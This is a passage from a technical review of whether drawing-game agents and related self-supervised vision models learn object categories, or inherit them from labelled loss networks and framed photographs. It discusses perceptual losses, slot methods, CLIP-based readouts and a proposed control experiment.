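| Basic game | 100, at random | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| Object-oriented, same photograph | 10, one of each kind | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Object-oriented, different photograph | 10, one of each kind | 82.7% | 81.1% |

With the perceptual loss, the drawings in the different-photograph game became more like symbols, and were much the same for every photograph of a kind. This is expected, because the details of one dog don't help in finding another. But choosing the photographs requires labels, so this version of the game is not self-supervised, and its drawings are not evidence that the agents learned about kinds without labels.

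Agents trained with the game loss alone scored 82.7%, even though the sender and receiver had different photographs. Their drawings must therefore have conveyed something common to photographs of the same kind, yet people could not read them. A drawing that looks like scribble can thus contain information about category. A tester who judges category by whether a drawing looks right will miss this information, and a receiver trained with the sender would detect it better.

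The size of the agents' networks also affects how symbol-like the drawings are. In the different-photograph game with Caltech-101, Mihai and Hare widened the networks so that the sender condensed each photograph to 1,024 numbers instead of 64, and the communication rate rose from 50.5% to 65.0%. The smaller agents drew similar pictures for all chairs, while the larger ones drew individual chairs differently, although the game did not reward this. Agents may therefore draw similar things alike partly because their networks can hold little detail. Any comparison between losses should use networks of the same size.

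### Success without a concept of the object

Before anyone tried drawing, researchers had reason to doubt that such games teach agents about objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined a token game by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues in which the agents receive pairs of images. The two agents' internal representations came to match almost perfectly, but they did not capture what kinds of things the images showed. Facebook's summary of the study, *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things*, explains that the agents could agree on an image without any information that a Boston terrier and a Chihuahua are both dogs. They even succeeded with visual noise, which contained no objects.

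Choosing between two images takes only one bit, so the agents can use almost any consistent difference between them, such as which is brighter. A harder game would not necessarily force them to represent objects. Before the drawing work, Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, tested a game with 128 images from CIFAR-10, another collection of ten kinds of things. The sender could use up to five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. A message that gave only the kind of object would lead to the right image about 7% of the time. The agents reached 90% or more, so their messages must have distinguished between images of the same kind.

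To measure how much of the message concerned the kind of object, Mihai and Hare averaged the positions, in the receiver's ranking of all 128 images, of those that showed the same kind of object as the target. If the message fully conveyed the kind, these images would fill the top places and their positions would average about 7. If the message was a perfect hash code, only the target would be near the top and the average would be about 60. They called this a measure of "objectness", which confirms that they used the word to mean category, and they admitted that the measure was crude.

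They compared three encoders. One was trained on ImageNet labels and then frozen, one was frozen with random weights, and one was trained during the game. They also ran a version of the game in which each agent received its own randomly cropped and recoloured copy of the target.

| Encoder | Rate, same image | Average position, same image | Rate, altered copies | Average position, altered copies |
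|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, frozen | 90% | 46.3 | 48% | 38.1 |
| Random weights, frozen | 93% | 51.7 | 42% | 47.9 |
| Learned during the game | 94% | 57.1 | 72% | 42.4 |

When both agents received the same image, the encoder that learned during the game gave the highest communication rate and came closest to a pure hash code. The harder game had not forced the agents to represent objects. Much of the information in the messages about kinds of things came from an encoder trained on labels. The drawing agents used the same type of encoder, so the same may be true of their drawings.

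Altering the copies made a large difference. A code for exact pixel values is of little use when the receiver's copy has different ones, so the agents had to rely on something that survives cropping and recolouring. The encoder that learned during the game then conveyed more about the kind of object than the label-trained encoder had with identical images. When the sender also had to work out how far the image had been turned, the average position fell to 37.2, with a communication rate of 53%. These agents had neither labels nor a perceptual loss. Their average is still far from 7, but it shows that a game alone can lead agents to convey some information about category, and it provides a baseline that a perceptual loss ought to beat.

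### Drawing for many partners

Two agents that train only with each other can settle on any private code. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested the effect of having more partners by training separate groups of agents in which every sender played with every receiver. The agents had their own encoders, not a shared frozen one, and trained without a perceptual loss. After training, Kim paired senders with receivers from other groups.

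The receiver chose from ten images, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, agents trained in groups of one (one sender and one receiver) succeeded with strangers 22.9% of the time. Agents from groups of 256 succeeded 89.8% of the time, close to the 95% they reached within their own group. On CIFAR-10, success with strangers rose from 15.7% for groups of one to 46.0% for groups of 64, compared with 60% within a group. Kim stopped training when each group reached the same internal success rate, so the larger groups' advantage with strangers did not come from being better at the game overall. Making the networks more than four times as large, without adding partners, brought no systematic improvement. Success with strangers grew much more slowly when many senders trained with one receiver, or many receivers with one sender.

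Kim also tested whether the drawings resembled their targets. To get reference sketches, Kim trained a separate sender with a perceptual loss and no receiver, so its only task was to produce a likeness. Drawings from larger groups were closer to these sketches, both pixel by pixel and in the features of another network. Agents whose drawings were closer to the reference also did better with strangers (correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74).

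Kim's explanation is that a code that has to work for many partners at once can't rely on private conventions, and that unrelated groups can all arrive at drawings that resemble the target. That is plausible, but the correlations pool agents from groups of every size. Resemblance and success with strangers both rise with group size, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing agents from groups of the same size would be a better test. The strangers were also agents rather than people, and Kim notes that even the largest groups' drawings remain highly abstract to people.

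Kim's choice of images matters most for the question of objectness. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sender and receiver had different images of the same class, and the receiver's ten options included one from each class. Labels determined the choice of images, and the agents succeeded by conveying the class, as in Mihai and Hare's different-photograph game. The loss networks used to make the reference sketches had also been trained with labels. Kim also ran a version on CelebA without labels, in which both agents had the same image of a face, and larger groups again did better with unfamiliar partners. But Kim compared drawings with reference sketches only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it is unknown whether more partners would make drawings resemble their targets in a game without labels.

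## Auditing the training signal: feature errors, hidden labels and framed photographs

The drawing game uses no labels, but information about objects can still enter through the loss and the choice of photographs. A perceptual loss brings in whatever its loss network learned earlier. A photograph of a ship usually has the ship in the middle because the photographer aimed at it. Before crediting the agents with discovering objects, a tester should work out how much of the result these two sources could account for alone.

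### Why pixel errors neglect small objects

The pixel loss gives every pixel the same weight, so a small object contributes little to it. Take a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, that contains an object of 4 by 4 pixels, 0.5 brighter than its surroundings. If a network rebuilds the image without the object, 16 pixels are each wrong by 0.5 and the total squared error is 16 × 0.5² = 4. Now suppose the network rebuilds the object perfectly but makes the whole image too bright by δ. The error is 4,096δ², which also comes to 4 when δ is about 0.03. Most people would miss the change in brightness and notice the missing object. In general, leaving out an object that covers *n* of an image's *N* pixels, with contrast *c*, costs as much as a brightness shift of

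$$\delta=c\sqrt{n/N}.$$

This matters most when a network can store only a few numbers per image. An autoencoder has this limit. Its encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the embedding, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the embedding. If overall brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, storing the brightness reduces the squared error by about 41 per image (4,096 × 0.1²), while storing everything about the object reduces it by at most 4.

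An object that moves around is harder still. Suppose it appears equally often in each of 256 non-overlapping squares. A linear autoencoder, which can only multiply by matrices, needs a separate number for almost every square, and each number lowers the error by only 4/256 ≈ 0.016 on average. A more flexible network could store the position as two coordinates, but training would have to reach that solution in small steps, and near misses barely lower the error. Drawing the object one pixel too high and one pixel too far right leaves 14 pixels wrong, for an error of 3.5. At two pixels off in each direction, the error is 6, which is worse than leaving the object out.

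Features can avoid part of this problem because many of them respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels $x_i$ in a small window. If its weights $w_i$ add up to zero, a uniform change in brightness has no effect:

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta)=\sum_i w_i x_i+\delta\sum_i w_i=\sum_i w_i x_i.$$

With such filters, the brightness shift adds no error, while a missing object still adds error at all of its edges. Real networks also have filters whose weights do not cancel, so the advantage is only partial. Deeper features cover larger windows, so an object in slightly the wrong place can still partly match. Scaling the feature vectors to length one, as Mihai and Hare do, also gives faint patterns more weight relative to strong ones.

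None of this is specific to objects. Gravel and leaves are full of edges, and a feature loss gives them more weight too.

### What the autoencoder experiments found

*Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki, 2020) measures how much the choice of loss matters by comparing autoencoders trained with a pixel loss to autoencoders trained with a perceptual loss. The perceptual loss used the early layers of AlexNet, an old ImageNet classifier. Some of the autoencoders were variational, which means that training added random noise to their embeddings. The researchers then trained small predictors on the finished embeddings.

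The experiment used three collections of images. In frames from Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the predictors had to locate a small spacecraft. In STL-10, the collection from the drawing game, they had to name the kind of thing in the photograph. In SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped to single digits, they had to name the digit. The best results for each loss were:

| Task | Predictor | Pixel loss | Perceptual loss |
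|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, average error in pixels | Small network | 12.7 | 1.2 |
| Spacecraft, average error in pixels | Linear | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| STL-10, share correct | Small network | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| STL-10, share correct | Linear | 45.9% | 64.9% |
| Digits, share correct | Small network | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Digits, share correct | Linear | 47.5% | 71.2% |

The perceptual loss reduced the error in locating the spacecraft by a factor of eleven. With the pixel loss, the small networks' error stayed near 13 pixels whether the embedding had 32 numbers or 256. Those embeddings probably contained almost no information about the craft's position, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

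The digit results show why a tester should fix the type of predictor in advance. Small networks could identify the digits about equally well from either kind of embedding, so both contained the information. Linear predictors did far better with the embeddings from the perceptual loss, which had put the information into a simpler form. Even the perceptual loss, however, left much of the information about the spacecraft's position in a form that a linear predictor could not use.

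Accurate reconstructions did not indicate good embeddings. When Pihlgren and colleagues retrained all the decoders with a pixel loss, embeddings from pixel-trained autoencoders reproduced STL-10 photographs more accurately than those from perceptually trained ones, but were much worse for identifying what the photographs showed.

The spacecraft is small but visually distinctive, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the loss favours objects in particular or anything with a strong local pattern. A simple control would be to add a drifting patch of visual noise, the same size as the craft, to every frame. If the embeddings recorded the noise as precisely as the craft, it would be wrong to say that the loss encourages "objectness".

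A follow-up separates the effect of the loss from that of the encoder, which the drawing experiments did not do. In *Pretraining Image Encoders without Reconstruction via Feature Prediction Loss*, Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2020) gave some autoencoders the raw image as input and others AlexNet's features. On the Lunar Lander frames, the autoencoders trained with a pixel loss did much worse than the rest, whichever input they had. Good input features were therefore not enough to keep the spacecraft's position in the embedding unless the loss gave that position enough weight.

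### Slots that rebuild features

Naming or locating one thing per image does not require a system to divide a scene into parts. Slot methods attempt this division without labels. A slot is one of a fixed set of vectors, often seven, that compete to describe the parts of a scene. The competition comes from a change to the attention formula. For patch *i* and slot *s*, the weight is

$$a_{is}=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(k_i\cdot q_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

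where $k_i$ is the patch's key, $q_s$ the slot's query and *d* the length of the vectors. The sum runs over slots, so each patch has a total weight of one to divide among them, and a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The procedure updates every slot from the patches assigned to it and repeats this several times. A decoder then has to rebuild the scene from the slots alone. Because a slot can hold only so much, the error is usually lower when the patches in one slot have a lot in common.

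What image parts must have in common to share a slot depends on what the model is trained to reconstruct. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026) recount in *Slot-RAE* that early slot methods reconstructed pixels, using simple decoders that could not handle the appearance of natural photographs. DINOSAUR (Seitzer et al., 2023) reconstructs DINO's patch features instead, and it found objects in natural scenes. This is probably because a dog's ear and flank can differ greatly in their pixels but have related DINO features, so one slot can describe both compactly.

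DINOSAUR predicts frozen DINO features directly and never produces an image to compare, so it does not use a perceptual loss in the narrow sense, but the same audit applies. DINO learned without labels, so DINOSAUR is evidence that a label-free feature target can lead to object-like groups. But if DINO's features already group patches by object, the slots may have added little.

Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Slots* by comparing slots with the patch features they were built on. For DINOv2, they used a probe that decides whether two patches lie on the same object. For the slot methods, they counted two patches as lying on the same object if both had gone to the same slot. The test used 500 photographs with at least five objects each. FT-DINO and GLASS in the table are newer slot methods.

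| Grouping method | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on patch features | 71.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| FT-DINO | 75.4% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| GLASS | 69.0% | 67.2% | 62.1% |

The probe performed better in every case except FT-DINO on large objects, but it had the advantage of training on human-drawn outlines, while DINOSAUR trained without any. The result therefore shows that the patch features contain accessible information about grouping, but not that they would divide a scene better than slots without labelled examples.

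Dev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by connecting each representation to a language model, training the combination to answer questions about pictures, and comparing the answers. With one of the larger language models, DINOv2's patch features scored 86.8 on questions about whether a given object was present, against 82.6 for DINOSAUR's slots. On a test of locating an object from a description, the scores were 67.4 and 35.5. Patch features scored higher in nearly all such comparisons, though slots were slightly ahead in a few.

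Seven slot vectors can hold less information than hundreds of patch vectors, so some loss was inevitable. To see whether compression explained all of it, Dev and colleagues kept the regions that FT-DINO's slots had marked out but replaced each slot's vector with the average of the DINOv2 features in its region. A linear predictor classified objects correctly 61.2% of the time from these averages, compared with 49.1% from the slots themselves. With 144 slots, the figures were 77.7% and 68.9%. For DINOSAUR with seven slots, accuracy was 62.8% either way. FT-DINO's slots had evidently lost information about the kind of object that averaging preserved.

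Slots can still help, provided that they divide the scene well and preserve the features. When both methods used averaged DINOv2 features, FT-DINO's more accurate regions led to better answers than DINOSAUR's.

A richer target can also make results worse. Chapin and colleagues found that DINOSAUR's decoders did worse on COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday scenes, with features from DINOv3 than with features from its predecessor, DINOv2. They suspect that simple decoders cannot rebuild the more complex features from a few slots. Their own method, which uses a more powerful decoder, benefited from DINOv3.

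Chapin and colleagues also classify several recent slot methods, including GLASS, as weakly supervised. Nobody labelled objects for the slots, but the methods have a hidden source of supervision because they rely on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures paired with text. The drawing agents are open to the same criticism.

### Labels inside the loss network

VGG16 learned from labels and CLIP from captions, so the agents may have inherited their categories from people and not discovered them.

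We can trace the route in the mathematics. For one layer $\phi$ of the loss network, leaving out the scaling to length one, the gradient that training sends back to the pixels of the sketch *S* is

$$\nabla_S\lVert\phi(S)-\phi(I)\rVert^2=2\,J(S)^{\top}\bigl(\phi(S)-\phi(I)\bigr).$$

Here *I* is the photograph, and the matrix $J(S)$ gives how much each feature changes with each pixel of the sketch. The formula doesn't include the photograph's label, but $\phi$ and $J$ both depend on the network's weights, which were trained using labels. If VGG16's deep features separate ships from lorries because it was trained to tell them apart, then lines that give the sketch ship-like features will reduce the loss for a photograph of a ship. VGG16 was also the agents' encoder, which gave them a second source of the same information.

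In a follow-up study, Pihlgren and colleagues trained encoders without rebuilding the image. Instead, the decoder had to predict AlexNet's features from the embedding. The resulting embeddings were as good as those from an ordinary perceptual loss or better, and on the Lunar Lander frames training took only about 60% as long. Pihlgren and colleagues compare the method to knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce what a trained network computes. If copying AlexNet's features works as well as a perceptual loss, then a perceptual loss may owe much of its benefit to copying too. Because AlexNet learned from labeled images, an encoder that copies its features also learns from those labels indirectly, even if it never receives one itself.

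STL-10 makes the problem worse, because its photographs come from ImageNet. AlexNet and VGG16 were trained on ImageNet too, and their training may have included some of the same photographs. STL-10 was meant for testing how well a system can use unlabelled photographs when labelled ones are scarce. Pihlgren and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not count as performing that task, because their loss network was trained on ImageNet. The same reservation applies to drawings of STL-10 photographs.

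Some evidence fits inheritance. Pihlgren and colleagues compared loss networks in 2023 and found that the latest of the four layers they tried was usually best for STL-10, while a middle layer was usually best for house numbers. They suggest that late layers are specialised for ImageNet's classes and so help most with similar pictures. The sketches in the drawing game also gained structure as the loss moved to later layers.

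Inheritance cannot be the whole explanation. ImageNet has no classes for digits, so AlexNet's labels could not have taught it the difference between a 3 and an 8, yet the perceptual loss raised linear predictors' accuracy on house numbers from 47.5% to 71.2%. Training on labels evidently produces some features that are useful well beyond the labelled categories, and training without labels might produce them too. An intermediate test would compare drawings of things that have an ImageNet class with drawings of equally simple things that have none. If only the first group were recognisable, inheritance would be the better explanation.

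### What happens when the labels are removed

Mihai and Hare recognised the problem and proposed testing it directly by replacing VGG16's weights with weights learned by a self-supervised method such as Barlow Twins. That method trains a network to give two altered copies of a photograph the same features while keeping the features from duplicating one another. In the 2022 thesis, Mihai still asks whether the drawings result from ImageNet's labels or are "in some way more generic than that", and lists the replacement as future work. Nobody appears to have published the result for the drawing game since. Kim's 2026 study does not answer the question, because its loss networks had also learned from labels.

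Mihai did run a related test in the earlier game with tokens, by changing the encoder. One version used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and different features to other photographs. Mihai again measured the average rank the receiver gave to images showing the same kind of thing as the target. A lower number means that the messages convey more about what kind of thing the target shows.

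| Frozen encoder | Rate, same image | Average position, same image | Rate, altered copies | Average position, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 90% | 46.3 | 48% | 38.1 |
| Trained with SimCLR | 84% | 39.5 | 43% | 39.0 |

When both agents received the same image, messages based on the self-supervised encoder conveyed more about the kind of object than messages based on the encoder trained with labels, so labels were not necessary for that information to reach the messages. The advantage disappeared when the agents received separately cropped and recoloured copies, perhaps because this version of the game, like SimCLR's training, already favours features that survive such changes. The experiment is encouraging for the proposed test but cannot replace it, because the game had no perceptual loss.

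The closest thing to the missing control comes from a different task, recovering the three-dimensional shape of a face from one photograph. *Unsupervised Learning of Probably Symmetric Deformable 3D Objects from Images* (Wu, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) trains a network to do this by separating the image into depth, surface colour, lighting and viewpoint, then recombining them to rebuild the photograph. Because faces are roughly symmetrical, the network must also rebuild the photograph after flipping the depth and colour from left to right. The loss combines a pixel error with a perceptual loss on a middle layer of VGG16.

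Wu and colleagues swapped the labelled VGG16 for one that had learned only to tell how far a picture had been turned. This is close to an ideal comparison, because the architecture stayed the same. They measured the results on computer-generated faces whose true shape was known:

| Loss network | Depth error (× 100) | Average error in surface angle |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 trained on labels | 0.793 | 16.5° |
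| VGG16 trained on rotations | 0.815 | 15.9° |
| No perceptual loss | 0.931 | 17.9° |

The self-supervised loss network kept about 84% of the improvement in depth and did slightly better on surface angles. The differences between the two loss networks are small compared with the reported spread, so the two networks performed about equally well, and this use of a perceptual loss did not need labels.

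But the task concerned shape, and every image in the comparison showed a face, so a loss network could help without containing any information that separates faces from cars. The photographs were also cropped closely around the head, so the network never had to find the object. Zhang and colleagues found that self-supervised networks match human judgements about as well as classifiers do, but this result has a similar limit because the judgements concerned visible damage to small crops. Both results make it plausible that a self-supervised loss network would produce recognisable sketches, but neither study tested whether people or classifiers could name the kind of thing in a picture.

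The largest comparison of loss networks does not settle the question either, because Pihlgren and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet's labels, a limitation they acknowledge. Their finding that better classifiers do not make better loss networks is indirect evidence that a perceptual loss does not work mainly by passing on ImageNet's categories. If it did, we might expect the networks that had learned those categories best to have an advantage, at least on STL-10. The evidence is weak, because even the worst of these classifiers, with an accuracy of 57%, had learned a great deal from the labels.

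In the same comparison, the choice of layer mattered a great deal, and the best layer varied with the task. For sharpening low-resolution photographs, it was usually the earliest. The control should therefore include several layers of each network, because comparing only one layer of a labelled network with the same layer of a self-supervised one could make a poor choice of layer look like an effect of labels.

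### What the photographer supplies

Even without labels, ImageNet's photographs reflect human choices about objects. People chose each picture because it showed a particular kind of thing, and most of the pictures have one main subject near the centre. In those pictures the photographer has already picked out an object from its surroundings, so a system that summarises the whole image will mostly summarise that object.

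Framing can also influence self-supervised methods that match different crops of one photograph, such as DINO and SimCLR. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as high as the photograph and is placed at random. Every crop then includes the exact centre of the photograph. If the subject is there, any two crops will both contain part of it, and the network can match them by representing the subject. A crop includes a point a tenth of the way in from the left edge and a tenth of the way down from the top with a probability of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so two crops both include a small object there just 0.16% of the time. In a street scene with many such objects, two crops often show different things, and matching them may teach the network more about streets than about objects such as bicycles.

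In the drawing game, a centred subject makes the sender's task easier, because the 20 lines can follow the strongest outline in the picture, which usually belongs to the subject. A sketch that resembles a ship therefore shows that the system can convey the kind of thing that dominates an image, but not that it could pick out a ship in a crowded harbour.

A camera worn by someone moving around produces much less tidy images. *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single 65-minute film of a walk through Zurich as its main training set. Objects in the film overlap, leave the picture and change in size as the camera moves. The study trains eight self-supervised methods on this film from scratch, all with the same small vision transformer.

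Two of the tests are relevant here. In the object-discovery test, the system places a box around an object in a photograph without having been trained on boxes, and the score is the share of photographs in which the box fits well enough. In the classification test, a linear probe predicts which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a photograph belongs to.

| Method trained on the film | Object discovery | Linear probe on ImageNet |
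|---|---|---|
| DoRA | 24.1% | 29.6% |
| SimCLR | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| MAE | 35.9% | 13.0% |
| iBOT | 36.3% | 27.5% |
| DINO | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| AttMask | 37.8% | 25.4% |
| MoCo-v3 | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| EgoViT | 45.2% | 34.0% |

Random guessing would pick the right class 0.1% of the time, so DINO's encoder gained a good deal of information about kinds of things from an hour of street film. MAE, which was trained with a pixel loss, got nearly the same object-discovery score as DINO, but its features were far less useful for identifying classes.

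Framed photographs are therefore not essential for learning something about objects. The main comparison cannot show how much they help, because every method in it trained on the film. A fair comparison would need a second set of encoders trained on the same number of framed photographs. The test photographs were also framed, so a tester should check how well a fixed box in the middle of every picture would score. Tan and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so small differences between methods mean little.

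EgoViT, Tan and colleagues' own method, also needs an audit. It groups patches into possible objects, encourages each group to keep similar features from frame to frame, and trains the network to predict depth. The film has no depth measurements, so they generated them with another pretrained network, which may have introduced outside knowledge about where objects end. In shorter training runs, the object-discovery score was 27.5% with none of the three components, 35.9% without depth and 38.3% with all three. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on the generated depth.

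A film of this kind is not completely free of framing either, because the person recording a walk through a city still decides where to go and which way to face. A camera on a robot that moved at random would be a stricter test. Tan and colleagues also trained EgoViT on roughly hour-long films from other cities, some of them shot partly at night, and obtained similar scores, so the result does not depend on the sights of Zurich.

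### A control experiment for the drawing game

One experiment could test both objections by varying the loss network and the images independently. The loss network would either have random weights or be trained without labels, with labels, or with captions. The agents would play the game with framed or unframed images, giving eight combinations.

Everything else should stay the same. All four loss networks need the same architecture, because comparing VGG16 with CLIP's vision transformer would change the design as well as the training. The agents should have their own encoder, identical in all eight combinations and trained without labels, so that labels can enter only through the loss. The labelled and self-supervised loss networks should train on the same photographs. The tester should also adjust the weight of the perceptual loss so that it influences the sketches to a similar degree in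 every case. Otherwise a network whose features vary more would have a stronger effect for reasons unrelated to labels.

To vary the framing without changing the subject matter, a tester could take scenes in which people have outlined every object and cut two images of the same size from each, one centred on an object and one from a random position. The tester would use the outlines only to prepare and score the images, and would not give them to the agents. Frames from first-person film could then provide a harder test.

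The outcome to measure is the share *A* of sketches from which a judge can name the kind of object. The judge could be a person, or a classifier that played no part in training. CLIP should not judge sketches that a CLIP loss helped to produce. When an unframed image contains several kinds of object, naming any of them should count, with a correspondingly higher allowance for guessing. For each set of images, the tester can then calculate how much of the benefit of labels remains without them:

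$$R=\frac{A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{labelled}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

The subscripts refer to the self-supervised, random and labelled loss networks. A value near 1 means labels add nothing, and a value near 0 means the benefit comes from the labels. The ratio is meaningful only if the labelled network clearly beats the random one.

The possible results would have different meanings:

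| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Labelled and captioned networks work, but the self-supervised one is no better than random | The agents inherit the categories from people |
| The self-supervised network works about as well as the labelled one, and both beat random | Training on images alone is enough, and labels are unnecessary |
| The random network works as well as the others | The architecture and the game are enough, and pretraining adds nothing |
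| The captioned network is far ahead | Captions help, or its larger collection of images does |
| Pretrained networks beat random only on framed images | The loss helps to convey a subject that the photographer has already picked out |
| The self-supervised network beats random on unframed images too | The agents can convey kinds of objects without labels or framing in the game |

Training with the game loss alone and with the game loss plus a pixel loss would also make the results easier to interpret. Success with a self-supervised loss network means little unless it exceeds both baselines.

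The experiment would not take long. Mihai reports about ten seconds for each pass through the STL-10 training data and 250 passes per run, or roughly 42 minutes per run. Once the loss networks were available, ten runs of each of the eight combinations would take about 56 hours on one graphics card of that period.

Even if the self-supervised network succeeded on unframed images, photographers' framing could still have influenced the result through the loss, because most publicly available self-supervised networks were trained on photographs with centred subjects, like ImageNet's. The tester would then need to repeat the test on unframed images, using a loss network trained only on first-person film. If the sketches were still recognisable, neither labels nor photographers' habits could easily explain them. If they were not, the tester would have to check whether the network had simply seen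 too little variety before attributing the failure to the lack of framing, since an hour of film contains far less variety than a million photographs.

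## Naming the concepts a representation encodes

To judge whether agents have learned about kinds of things, a tester needs a way to name the concepts in a sketch or a set of features. The available methods can all identify concepts that aren't there, but they differ in how much they assume. Mihai and Hare's method assumes the most, because it uses a ready-made model to choose among ten fixed answers. Sparse autoencoders assume the least, because they find recurring patterns before anyone names them.

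### Naming sketches with CLIP

Because CLIP's training brings a picture's vector close to that of its text, a tester can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of short descriptions, or prompts. Mihai and Hare filled two templates, "a drawing of a ..." and "a photo of a ...", with the names of STL-10's ten classes, which gave 20 prompts. The readout for a sketch *S* is the class named in the nearest prompt, measured by cosine similarity:

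$$c(S)=\arg\max_{k}\;\max_{m}\;\cos\bigl(f(S),\,g(p_{k,m})\bigr)$$

Here *f* is CLIP's image encoder, *g* its text encoder, and $p_{k,m}$ the prompt for class *k* in template *m*. Mihai and Hare compared the readout with the true class in 8,000 games. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They also used CLIP to label the photographs the receiver chose. This gives the class rate, the share of games in which the receiver picks a photograph of the right kind of object.

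| Encoder | Added loss | Sketch named correctly | Sketch labelled a drawing | Class rate | Right kind among wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 7.3% | 100% | 85.6% | 49% |
| VGG16 | Layer-by-layer | 24.0% | 99.9% | 82.1% | 43% |
| VGG16 | Distorted-sketch | 41.2% | 99.9% | 76.5% | 54% |
| CLIP | None | 9.4% | 99.9% | 77.6% | 32% |
| CLIP | Layer-by-layer | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 90% |
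| CLIP | Distorted-sketch | 96.6% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 93% |

The last column follows from the class rates and the communication rates, assuming that CLIP labels correctly chosen photographs as accurately as it labels the targets (97.3%).

CLIP labelled the sketches no better than chance without an added loss, but with one it labelled the CLIP agents' sketches almost as accurately as the photographs. Using the templates, CLIP also matched at least 96% of sketches to "a drawing" and 99.4% of targets to "a photo", so the added losses had not produced images that CLIP confuses with photographs. But it matched the scribbles to "a drawing" just as reliably, so a match to "a drawing" is no evidence that a sketch depicts anything.

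The 7.3% rate is oddly low. If the scribbles were unrelated to the class, the rate would be very close to 10%, whichever names CLIP favoured, because the ten classes are equally common. Over 8,000 games, chance would rarely move it by more than about 0.7 points. The scribbles must therefore vary with the class in a way that CLIP matches to the wrong names. A table of which class received which name would show this pattern, which a count of correct names misses.

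When the receiver picks the wrong photograph, it may still pick one showing the right kind of object. Random wrong choices would do so about 10% of the time. For the VGG16 agents without an added loss, 49% of wrong choices were of the right kind, although CLIP could not name their sketches. Some of these matches may reflect appearance more than kind, since many photographs of aeroplanes show a lot of sky. For the CLIP agents, the added losses raised the figure from 32% to 90% or more. The encoder stayed the same, so the losses must have changed what the drawings conveyed to the receiver. This is better evidence than the 96% for the sketches, because here CLIP labels only ordinary photographs, and STL-10's own labels could be used instead.

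### Faults in the readout and how to repair them

The CLIP agents' 96% is partly built in, because Mihai and Hare trained them against the model that grades them. Let *u* and *v* be CLIP's vectors for a sketch and its photograph, $t_c$ the vector of the correct prompt, and $t_k$ that of any other prompt, all scaled to length one. Then

$$u\cdot(t_c-t_k)\;\ge\; v\cdot(t_c-t_k)-\lVert u-v\rVert\,\lVert t_c-t_k\rVert .$$

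The left side is the margin by which the correct name wins for the sketch, and the first term on the right is the same margin for the photograph. The added losses pull the sketch's features towards the photograph's, which tends to shrink $\lVert u-v\rVert$. Once this distance is small enough, the sketch must receive the same name as the photograph, even if a person would not recognise a ship in it. Mihai and Hare acknowledge this bias. People who saw some of the same sketches picked a photograph of the right kind less often than one would expect from CLIP's 96%.

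The VGG16 agents are a fairer test, since CLIP played no part in training them. Their rates of 24.0% and 41.2% are well above chance but modest. If a sketch conveyed only which of *G* groups of classes the object belongs to, and the grader guessed at random within that group, the grader would be right *G*/10 of the time. STL-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so telling animals from vehicles would be enough for 20%, and 41.2% corresponds to about four groups.

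An independent grader would remove the circularity, but it must be able to recognize line drawings, or its failures will be uninformative. One option is a classifier trained on Quick Draw, a collection of 50 million human drawings in 345 categories, which Mihai used for other drawing experiments. The tester should first check the classifier on drawings that people made from 20 straight lines.

The prompts also include only ten answers, with no "none of these", so even a scribble receives a name. A larger vocabulary makes lucky guesses rarer, since guessing among 345 equally likely categories succeeds 0.3% of the time. The tester would have to decide beforehand which near-synonyms count, such as "jet" for "aeroplane". Distractor prompts such as "a drawing of random lines" or "a drawing of waves" would identify sketches that show nothing, or only the setting. The scribbles from agents without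 an added loss can help to set a confidence threshold, for example one at which no more than 5% of them receive a name.

Finally, a correct class is evidence of category, not binding. CLIP condenses the whole sketch into one vector, so a sketch with a hull in one corner and a mast in another might still be closest to "ship". A simple control would be to move the 20 lines to random positions and repeat the readout. If CLIP still picks the same class, its choice depends on the pieces rather than their arrangement.

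Scenes with several objects allow a stricter test, especially if strokes are also removed. For a sketch of a photograph showing a dog beside a car, the tester would delete each stroke in turn and measure how much the scores for "dog" and "car" fall. Deleting strokes on the dog should mainly lower the "dog" score. Because deleting any stroke makes the sketch sparser, the tester should compare each fall with the effect of deleting other strokes of similar length. Also measuring the receiver's score for the target would show whether the receiver relies on the same strokes that make the dog recognisable.

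### Linear probes and control tasks

A readout of sketches can detect only what the agent draws. Researchers usually train a linear probe on labelled examples to find out what the encoder's features contain. The probe multiplies the feature vector by a learned matrix to produce one score per concept, then predicts the concept with the highest score. A known risk is that the probe itself learns the task and uses the features only to look up answers.

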